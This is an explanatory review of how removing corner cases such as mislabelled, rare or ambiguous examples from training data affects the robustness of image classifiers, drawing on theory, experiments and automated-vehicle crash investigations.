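# Corner cases in training data and the robustness of deep learning systems: what removing them does and does not achieve

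## What a corner case is and what it means for a model to be robust

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and it often fails on inputs that are rare, odd or ambiguous. Engineers call these inputs corner cases. Several research groups have removed corner cases from training data, and their results seem to disagree. Some report a model that is harder to fool, while others report a model that can no longer handle rare inputs. They disagree partly because researchers use both "corner case" and "robust" to mean several different things, so a result about one kind of example and one measure of robustness may not hold for others.

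A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits, for example, takes a small grey image and returns a digit from 0 to 9. Developers fit it to a training set of images, each with a label, which is the digit someone recorded for that image. They then measure it on a test set of labelled images kept out of training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right.

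A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, which makes it a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A neural network computes a score for each class at every point and returns the class with the highest score, which divides the space into regions. The regions meet at the decision boundary, which *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines as the set of points where two classes tie for the top score.

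Much of the research uses a few public datasets: MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits; SVHN, photographs of house numbers; CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes; and ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Definitions of a corner case

One definition, in use for small image classifiers, rests on perturbation. If f is the classifier, y the true label of an input x, and ε a small change to the pixels, the corner cases are the set

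{x : f(x + ε) ≠ y}.

Researchers have searched for such inputs with a surprise score, which measures how different an input appears to the network from its training data. The definition doesn't specify how large ε may be or who chooses it. If ε is faint random noise, presumably few clean digits qualify. But if an adversary picks the worst ε, nearly all of them do, and the definition no longer picks out unusual inputs. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that for LeNet, an early image network, changes of less than 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) were enough to flip the answer on over 90% of MNIST test digits.

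Work on self-driving cars instead defines corner cases in terms of the driving task. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär et al., 2019) observed that no definition was universally accepted and proposed one for video from a car's front camera. It defines a corner case as a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern driving system cannot predict. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable, but it does not count because it is in the sky and has no bearing on the driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path does not count either.

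Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) focus on the data in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They ask developers to search for inputs that come from class boundaries, or that are so rare that a random sample would be unlikely to contain them. Their example is a ball that rolls onto the road from behind a parked vehicle. The inputs must also be ones the system is meant to process correctly, so a smudge with no digit in it falls outside the catalogue's definition, however rare it is. The smudge does not clearly fit the perturbation definition either, since it has no true label y.

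An input can be a corner case under one of these definitions but not another. For example, a rare digit that the classifier reads correctly both before and after small changes is a corner case by the catalogue's standard but an ordinary input by the perturbation standard. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) uses the error-based definition, which counts any input that produces unexpected or incorrect behaviour, and notes that rarity need not define a corner case.

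*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as a new input that, together with its label, has a probability close to zero under the training data. Foggy streets are corner cases for a system trained only in clear weather, and they stop being corner cases once the developers add fog to the training set. By this definition, deleting the only foggy images from a training set turns foggy streets into corner cases.

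In the broad sense, a corner case is an input that is rare, atypical, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and that a model is likely to get wrong. This sense covers nearly everything that researchers have deleted as corner cases.

### Four kinds of corner case

That broad usage covers four kinds of example, which call for different treatment. Each has a counterpart among the digits.

- A mislabelled example is a clear image with the wrong label, such as a plain 1 that someone recorded as a 7. MNIST had a reputation for being free of errors, but *Confident Learning* (2019) turned up blatant ones in its training set.
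- A boundary example lies close to the line between two classes. A 4 whose top strokes almost meet is nearly a 9, and two careful readers might disagree about it.
- A rare group is a correctly labelled way of writing a digit that makes up a small share of its class. In a collection made mostly by people who write a plain 7, the 7 with a bar through its stem is one.
- A junk image has no right answer: a smudge, a blank scan, or a photograph of a truck that ended up among the digits.

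Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, draw some of these distinctions in terms of probability. Mislabelling changes the probability of a label given the image but not the distribution of images. An outlier, such as the truck, lies where the distribution of digits has zero probability, while an atypical example lies where that probability is small but above zero. Seedat et al. conclude that outliers are candidates for filtering, whereas atypical examples are valid data, and a developer may need more of them.

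Most automatic methods for finding corner cases compute a single number, which can group examples that are unusual for different reasons. For example, the score might be one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the recorded label. If the classifier gives the label 7 a probability of 0.02 for the 1 recorded as a 7, that example scores 0.98. A barred 7 that resembles little else in the training set might get a probability of 0.10 and score 0.90. A smudge would also score 0.90 if the classifier spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, and the ambiguous 4 would score around 0.5. A cut-off at 0.85 would remove the mislabelled 1, the rare barred 7 and the smudge, and a cut-off at 0.45 would also remove the ambiguous 4. Scores based on how late a network learns an example, or how often it gets the example wrong during training, have the same problem. Papers call any high-scoring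 example "hard", whatever the reason for its score.

Seedat and colleagues tested 13 such scores on eight types of planted hardness, in over 14,000 experimental set-ups. Random label errors and unrelated images were comparatively easy to find, while plausible errors, such as a 1 labelled as a 7, and atypical examples were harder. The researchers also state that a user cannot tell from such scores which type of hardness a dataset contains.

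*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows that the images models persistently get wrong can be a mix of hard and mislabelled ones. Of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which people have relabelled twice, 1,892 were misclassified by all 66 classifiers tested. Among those with a settled relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% fit the usual idea of a hard image, a correctly labelled picture of a single object in which no classifier named anything present. These images are for testing, not training, but persistent failure is ambiguous in training data too, since it can mean either that an example is hard or that its label is wrong.

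Even people disagree about which labels are wrong. The two relabellings that Guo used agree on whether a label is right for 86% of images, and the other one puts the share of wrong labels at 15.7%. An earlier audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), put the share at no less than 6% for the same images. The kinds of corner case also overlap. In a dataset of scanned documents, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) finds label errors in 31.26% of the category "letter". These errors are concentrated at the border with "memo", which the auditors' criteria describe as frequently unclear, so many of the mislabelled documents are also boundary examples. Better-calibrated scores may help somewhat. Calibration brings a model's stated confidence into line with how often it is right, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports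 that this helps detectors tell mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones in small classes.

### Four meanings of robustness

The robustness radius belongs to a single input. It is the size of the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x),

where r is the alteration and ‖r‖ its length. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes by the sign of w·x + b, the radius is the straight-line distance from x to the boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the radius is 4.

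A deep network has a curved boundary, and no simple formula gives the radius, which is the distance from an input x to that boundary. The DeepFool method replaces the boundary near x with a flat approximation, steps to it, and repeats until the network's answer changes. The alteration it finds fools the network, but a smaller one may exist, so the method can overstate the radius. Certification methods instead prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. *MACER* (2020) calls that size the certified radius, and it is a lower bound on the true one. Definitions of the radius also differ for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Under the DeepFool definition, a confident mistake can have a large radius, whereas *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) sets it to zero. This affects comparisons of the average radius before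 and after deleting training examples, because new mistakes can raise the average under the DeepFool definition.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs in a test set that the classifier still gets right under any attack of a stated size. Equivalently, it is the share that the classifier gets right and whose radius is larger than that size. Testing with one particular attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack of the same size might cause more errors.

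To test accuracy under changed conditions, engineers add non-adversarial disturbances that a system will meet in use, such as sensor noise, fog, blur or rotation, and count the correct answers. Poretschkin and colleagues group these disturbances with deliberate attacks in one risk area called robustness. However, a model that handles one disturbance may not handle even a similar one. They warn that a model trained and tested on images rotated by 90 degrees may have no robustness to a rotation of 45 degrees.

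Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of inputs it handles worst. It is commonly tested on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs divided into dark-haired men, dark-haired women, blond men and blond women. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 95.3% average accuracy and 44.9% worst-group accuracy for an ordinary model. For JTT, a method that trains a second time with extra weight on the first model's mistakes, the figures are 87.8% and 79.7%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports a similar increase in worst-group accuracy, from 37.8% to 86.7%, for a training method aimed at groups. That paper calls its figures "robust accuracy", although the photographs were unaltered.

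An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 7s from 4s using only the length of the horizontal bar across the stem. Plain 7s have a bar of length 0, barred 7s one of length 6, and 4s one of length 8. The classifier's boundary is halfway between the closest training examples of the two classes. With every example in the training set, the boundary is at a length of 7, between the barred 7s and the 4s. Deleting the barred 7s and retraining moves it to a length of 4. The test set has 95 plain 7s, 5 barred 7s and 100 4s, and the attack may lengthen or shorten a bar by up to 2.

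| Measure | All examples kept (boundary at 7) | Barred 7s deleted (boundary at 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 97.5% |
| Robust accuracy, attack of size 2 | 47.5% | 97.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 100% | 0% |

Before the deletion, every 4 is at a distance of 1 from the boundary, and the attack flips all the 4s and barred 7s. Afterwards, the 4s and plain 7s are at a distance of 4, and the attack no longer flips them. Robust accuracy more than doubles, but the classifier now labels every barred 7 as a 4. Someone who reported only clean and robust accuracy would describe a large gain in robustness and a 2.5-point drop in clean accuracy.

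Measures of robustness can also disagree in real experiments. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares its own method with an earlier one called PDE. PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the original data, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

### Standard and adversarial training

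Developers usually train a classifier by making its average error small. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model with internal settings θ does on an input x with label y, and standard training looks for the settings that solve

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

where E stands for the average over the examples. Nothing in this objective concerns the neighbourhood of an example. A model can fit every training digit and still have its boundary a hair's breadth away from many of them.

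An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model misclassify it. The change is often too faint for a person to see. The fast gradient sign method makes an adversarial example in a single step. It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then moves every pixel by a fixed small amount in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this type and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the permitted range of change.

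Adversarial training builds the attack into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of alterations δ that the attacker may use, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner part looks for the most damaging permitted alteration of each example. The outer part adjusts the model so that it does well even on those altered versions. In practice the two alternate: attack the current batch of images, update the model on the attacked images, and go on to the next batch.

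A small worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted alteration can do much harm, but nobody can be sure that PGD has found the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, and the resulting losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that PGD rarely misses something much worse, though they concede that isolated exceptions could exist. Their best networks in 2017 kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity, because the boundary has to stay outside a whole neighbourhood around every example, which makes it more complicated.

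For the 7s and 4s, there may be no boundary that can do that. If the attack can shift a bar by 2, barred 7s range from 4 to 8 and 4s from 6 to 10. These ranges overlap, so every boundary fails on altered versions of at least one of the two groups. If the training set has the same proportions as the test set, the boundary with the fewest worst-case errors protects the 100 4s and leaves the 5 barred 7s open to attack. Adversarial training can therefore fail to protect a rare group even when that group is still in the training set.

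### The memorisation score

A model can classify a training example correctly because it resembles the others, or because the model has in effect stored that one label. The word "memorisation" has several other uses, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, catalogue; in privacy research, for instance, it can refer to text that an outsider can extract from a language model. For classifiers, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, work with a difference between two probabilities:

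mem(i) = Pr[example i classified correctly, trained with i] − Pr[example i classified correctly, trained without i].

The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs, because networks that start from different random settings end up slightly different. Suppose that networks trained with a particular barred 7 in the training set classify it correctly 98% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time. Its memorisation score is 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. A plain 7 would score close to zero, because the network can learn to recognise it from thousands of others.

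Measuring this directly would mean training many networks without each example in turn, which comes to millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, using a random 70% of the data for each network. Every example was therefore present for some networks and absent for others, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that example estimates its score. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or more, while memorisation mattered much less in MNIST, where the images vary less.

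They ran these experiments to test a theory that models must memorise rare examples to do well on similar ones. When they inspected the high-scoring examples, they found a mixture of atypical examples, outliers and mislabelled ones. A 1 labelled as a 7 can score 0.88, just as the barred 7 does, because no network would guess that label without having trained on that example.

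## Failures of deployed systems on rare inputs

Accident investigators have documented several cases in which an automated vehicle handled an unusual situation badly. Training data explains only some of them. A system may fail on a rare input because its training set contained no similar examples, too few of them, or wrongly labelled ones. It may also fail because the ordinary software around the learned model mishandles the model's output. In a car, that software includes rules for predicting where other road users will go and for deciding when to brake, and deleting training examples does not change those rules.

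Two US agencies produced most of the evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. The independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes.

### The crossing trailer in Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S struck the side of its trailer at 74 mph, killing the car's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. In a statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *driver killed in self driving car crash* (2016), Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky.

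The official findings suggest a more general limitation. The car's automatic emergency braking required its camera and radar to detect the same obstacle. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) states that the camera's classifier relied on a large dataset of the rear ends of vehicles, in which the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that the recorded data gave no sign that the car had detected any vehicle or object, and that the car neither warned the driver nor braked.

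NHTSA also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path. None of the companies the agency surveyed said their systems up to the 2016 model year could brake for crossing traffic. The failure therefore seems unlikely to have depended on a white trailer and a bright sky.

The training data is plausibly part of the cause. It is unclear from NHTSA's wording whether the dataset had no trailer sides or had them only as things the car should not brake for. Either way, the engineers had not set out to handle crossing traffic. NHTSA quotes an earlier industry project that had judged such crashes hard to predict and warned that braking for them could increase false alarms. Adding trailer sides to the dataset would probably not have been enough, because the radar would still have had to confirm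 the obstacle. A feature that could brake for objects the camera detected but could not classify also needed radar confirmation.

Crossing vehicles are not rare on the road. The NTSB cites an estimate that intersection crashes make up 36% of all crashes. If the trailer was a corner case, it was one relative to the training data, which is how Schmidt and colleagues use the term.

NHTSA found no defect. NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, caused by overreliance on automation. It calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. NTSB also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash by letting the driver disengage for long periods. In 37 minutes of automated driving, the system had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

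### The pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. All its classifications after the first came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence.

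| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
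| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been and predicted its path from what objects of the new class usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally travel along that lane, and it treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only from the observed movement of an object it had continually classified as a pedestrian.

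The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. Braking within the permitted limit could not have prevented the collision at either the start or the end of that second, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman.

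Uber's set-up also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The unstable classification could mean that the training set had too few people pushing bicycles, or too few at night. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical account of the software, does not describe the training data, so this is a guess. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that figure does not show how often anyone had crossed the street with a bicycle. The evidence for faulty handling outside the classifier is much stronger. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its class changed, removed the one-second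 delay and allowed braking to reduce the force of a collision.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software. It reported that this version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from better rules. It also does not show whether Uber had changed the training data.

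The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

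Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around it while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month, after a media report of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could drive on when stopped or stopping for a school bus. According to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this fault until an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars then sometimes calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo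 reported 12 related citations and no collisions, and said it had updated every affected car by 17 November.

According to this account, the cars responded to the bus correctly at first, then failed because of how prediction interacted with a rule about giving way. The new prediction method may have been a learned model, in which case its training data could have contributed to the failure. The filing gives no details of the method or its training data.

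A later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The mistake resembles a labelling error, but it happened while the car was in use. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

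The late 2025 repair may therefore have fixed one cause of the failure but not others. In November 2026 NHTSA began an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had been adequate. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

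### Hidden stratification in medical images

Medical datasets often group several forms of a disease under one label. A classifier can then do well on the class as a whole but badly on one of its forms, a problem known as hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their models were research classifiers, not devices used in hospitals.

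One example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The weaker result matters more clinically, because a patient who already has a drain has usually been diagnosed.

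The classifier probably learned to use the drain as a cue. The dataset included cases without a drain, but they were outnumbered and lacked the easiest feature to recognise. The researchers link hidden stratification more generally to low prevalence, poor labels, subtle visual features and misleading cues like the drain, and several of these can affect the same subgroup. A developer who deleted the positive images with the lowest scores would probably delete many of the undrained cases, making the drain an even stronger cue in the remaining data.

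### The limits of incident reports as evidence

The road investigations show that unusual situations can cause serious harm, and they identify some of those situations, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a system fails. Waymo's 12 citations fell between 25 September and 14 November 2025. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would have driven roughly 14 million miles over the period and received a little under one citation per million miles. But the relevant measure is failures per encounter with a stopped school bus. Twelve failures would be a rate of 1.2% if there were 1,000 encounters and 0.012% if there were 100,000. Some violations may also have gone without a citation.

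Overall safety figures do not fill this gap. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That could be true of a fleet that handled school buses badly, just as a model can have high average accuracy but low worst-group accuracy. NHTSA calculated that the crash rate of Tesla cars fell by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-keeping feature, but the calculation used all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and did not isolate crashes with crossing traffic. After the Williston crash, NTSB recommended that manufacturers report the miles driven with automated systems in use.

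Reported incidents are also a selective sample. The Austin bus had cameras to record vehicles that passed its stop arms, so failures around such buses are unusually likely to be discovered. In some accounts, it is unclear whether the software failed at all. NHTSA (2026) reports that in January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. This is close to a textbook corner case, but those facts alone cannot show whether the software mishandled a rare input or the child appeared too late for any driver to stop.

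Investigators often depend on the manufacturer for technical evidence. Only Tesla could retrieve the data from the Williston car, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. In the Tempe case, Uber itself ran the simulation of its revised software.

To find out whether different training data would have prevented one of these failures, someone would need to retrain the system with and without the relevant examples, keep everything else fixed, and test both versions on the same scene. None of these investigations reports such a test. Incident reports almost never identify which training examples developers kept or deleted. The account of the Williston classifier is more informative than most, though it describes the dataset only in general terms. These cases are therefore not direct evidence that removing corner cases causes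 or prevents accidents.

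## What theory predicts when unusual examples are fitted or removed

Theorists can work out exactly how including certain examples in training changes a model, but only for simplified data and models. Their results seem to conflict on whether to remove unusual examples. Fitting wrong labels makes a classifier easier to fool, but failing to fit rare examples makes it less accurate. Other theorists have worked out which examples to keep when a developer has to drop some.

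### Wrong labels and adversarial error

Neural networks can often fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones, and still do well on the test set. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it can be harmful when someone attacks the model.

Their theorem concerns adversarial error, which is one minus robust accuracy. Suppose that inputs cluster in k balls of radius ρ, and that all the inputs in a ball belong to the same class. Together the balls hold a share of at least c₁ of all inputs, and each holds at least c₂/k. The training set consists of m random examples, and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If

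m ≥ (k / (η c₂)) · ln(k / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ against attacks of size 2ρ.

The proof first shows that every ball probably contains a mislabelled training example. A random training example falls in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least c₂η/k. The chance that none of the m examples does so is at most exp(−c₂ηm/k), which is no more than δ/k for the stated m. The chance that any of the k balls lacks a mislabelled example is therefore at most δ. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker can move any input in the ball onto the mislabelled example by changing it by at most 2ρ. The classifier has fitted the wrong label there, so it gives the wrong answer.

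For example, suppose ten equally likely balls cover all the inputs, so that k = 10 and c₁ = c₂ = 1. With 1% of labels wrong and a required confidence of 95%, the formula gives 1,000 × ln 200, or about 5,300 examples. Around 53 of these have wrong labels, roughly five per ball. With 95% probability, an attacker can then fool any classifier that fits this training set, whatever the input. That classifier may still make no mistakes on unaltered inputs.

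The example also suggests that partial cleaning may achieve less than a developer would hope. If the developer deletes nine in ten of the wrong labels, about five remain, and on average four of the ten balls still contain at least one. Attacks would still succeed on about 40% of inputs, although only 0.1% of the labels are wrong.

The theorem applies to any classifier that fits the training labels, however it draws its boundary. This includes a classifier that is wrong only at the exact positions of the mislabelled training examples. An attacker would have to hit one of those positions precisely, which would be difficult in practice. So although the theorem proves that damaging alterations exist, they may be hard to find.

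### Experiments with flipped labels

To test the prediction, Sanyal and colleagues built a dataset from two MNIST images, one of a 0 and one of a 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples was a copy of one of these images with random noise added to the pixels. The researchers flipped a fraction of the labels, trained a small network, and attacked it with PGD, changing each pixel by at most about 0.25.

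The result depended on how much the copies varied. When the pixel noise was faint, copies of the same digit were nearly identical, and the network could not fit a wrong label on one without getting the others wrong. It left the wrong labels unfitted, and its test and adversarial errors both stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network could tell the copies apart and fitted every label. At the strongest setting, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label-noise rates while adversarial error rose considerably.

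A similar pattern appeared in experiments on the full MNIST dataset, where a fraction of the training digits had random labels. As that fraction grew, adversarial error rose sharply but ordinary test error rose much more slowly, so someone who checked only clean accuracy could easily miss the loss of robustness.

In the two-image dataset, most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation, as the proof would suggest. After 20 training steps, the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and there were far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 steps, when it had fitted both. By stopping training early, a developer may therefore get some of the benefit of removing wrong labels without having to find them.

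These experiments are good evidence that fitting wrong labels can cause vulnerability, because the researchers controlled how many labels were wrong. They are weaker evidence of how much cleaning an ordinary dataset would help, because the errors there are fewer and not random.

### Vulnerability without wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues warn that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, because networks are much more vulnerable in practice than fitted label errors alone would explain. They also attribute the vulnerability to standard training, which tends to produce decision boundaries that are too simple.

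The demonstration uses data in a plane. One class consists of discs centred on (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and the other of discs centred on (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on. Every label is correct. A straight line halfway between the two diagonal rows separates the classes perfectly, but if the discs have a radius of 0.346, the gap between the line and each disc is only 0.008.

A staircase-shaped boundary resists attacks much better. Its classifier rounds both coordinates of an input to the nearest whole number and checks whether their sum is even or odd. The boundary is 0.5 from the centre of every disc, which leaves a gap of about 0.154 between it and the disc's edge. An attack of size 0.145 therefore fails on every input, whereas it succeeds on about 14% of inputs against the straight line. The two classifiers have identical clean accuracy, and a developer who searched the training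 set for corner cases would find none that explained the difference in robustness.

The researchers tested a related idea on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to broader categories. They trained one network on the broad categories and another on the 100 classes, then added up the second network's scores within each category. The second network had a lower adversarial error at every attack size. The detailed labels may have forced it to learn features that distinguish the classes within a category, and these features may have made it more robust. If so, more information about the groups within a class can improve robustness in a way that deleting examples cannot.

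Another theorem in the paper gives a case where wrong labels do harm only if the model can fit them. For a constructed dataset with random label errors, the best-fitting classifier of a type too constrained to fit the errors makes no mistakes, even under small attacks. A more flexible type can fit every label and still have no test error, but its adversarial error is then at least 10%. In this case, a developer could avoid the harm by deleting the wrong labels or by choosing the more constrained type.

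### Random and natural label errors

Real data may not form balls that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a similar result without that assumption. Take any bounded region that holds a share μ of the inputs, and let K be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If the training set has at least

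(8K / (μη)) · ln(2K / δ)

examples, then with probability 1 − δ, any classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 against attacks of size ρ.

The theorem is more general, but its guarantee can be much weaker. In the example with ten balls, it requires about 48,000 examples instead of 5,300, and it guarantees only that the adversarial error is at least 25%. For images, K can be far larger. Covering the whole space of possible MNIST images for an attack of 0.2 per pixel would take more than 10^500 balls, and the theorem would require more training images than that. Yet Sanyal's experiments showed a strong effect with about 50,000 training images.

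Real digits fill only a small part of that space, so a better choice of region would reduce the number. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that this still could not explain the results on CIFAR-10. They also prove that nobody can improve the theorem much without further assumptions. In their counterexample, a classifier fits a very large number of wrong labels in a high-dimensional space, yet its adversarial error is close to zero. The training examples are so far apart that the classifier can confine its errors to a tiny region around each mislabelled one.

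Something about real networks must therefore make wrong labels more damaging than they need to be. Paleka and Sanyal suggest it is the shape of the regions where a network gives the wrong answer. In their example, the data lie along a line. A classifier could fit a wrong label by changing its answer only on a tiny stretch of that line. But it might also change its answer over a wide area just above the line, making the wrong region T-shaped. The classifier still gives the right answer for other inputs below the bar of the T, but an attacker can push them up into it. Paleka and Sanyal give some experimental evidence that networks behave like this, but they present the general claim as a conjecture.

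The pattern of label errors also affects how much harm they do. Most of the theory assumes uniform noise, in which every label is equally likely to be wrong. Paleka and Sanyal prove that uniform noise is nearly as harmful as errors placed by an adversary, if attacks on the uniformly noisy model can be twice as large and its training set is somewhat larger. Errors concentrated in rare groups can be far less harmful.

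Suppose that 10 common groups contain half of all inputs and 10,000 rare groups contain the other half. A training set of 1,000 examples has about 50 from each common group. If 10% of all labels are wrong, each common group has about five wrong labels, which can expose half of all inputs to attack. If the same number of wrong labels, about 100, all fall in the rare groups instead, a classifier can fit every one of them while exposing only about 0.5% of inputs, because each rare group contains just 0.005% of inputs.

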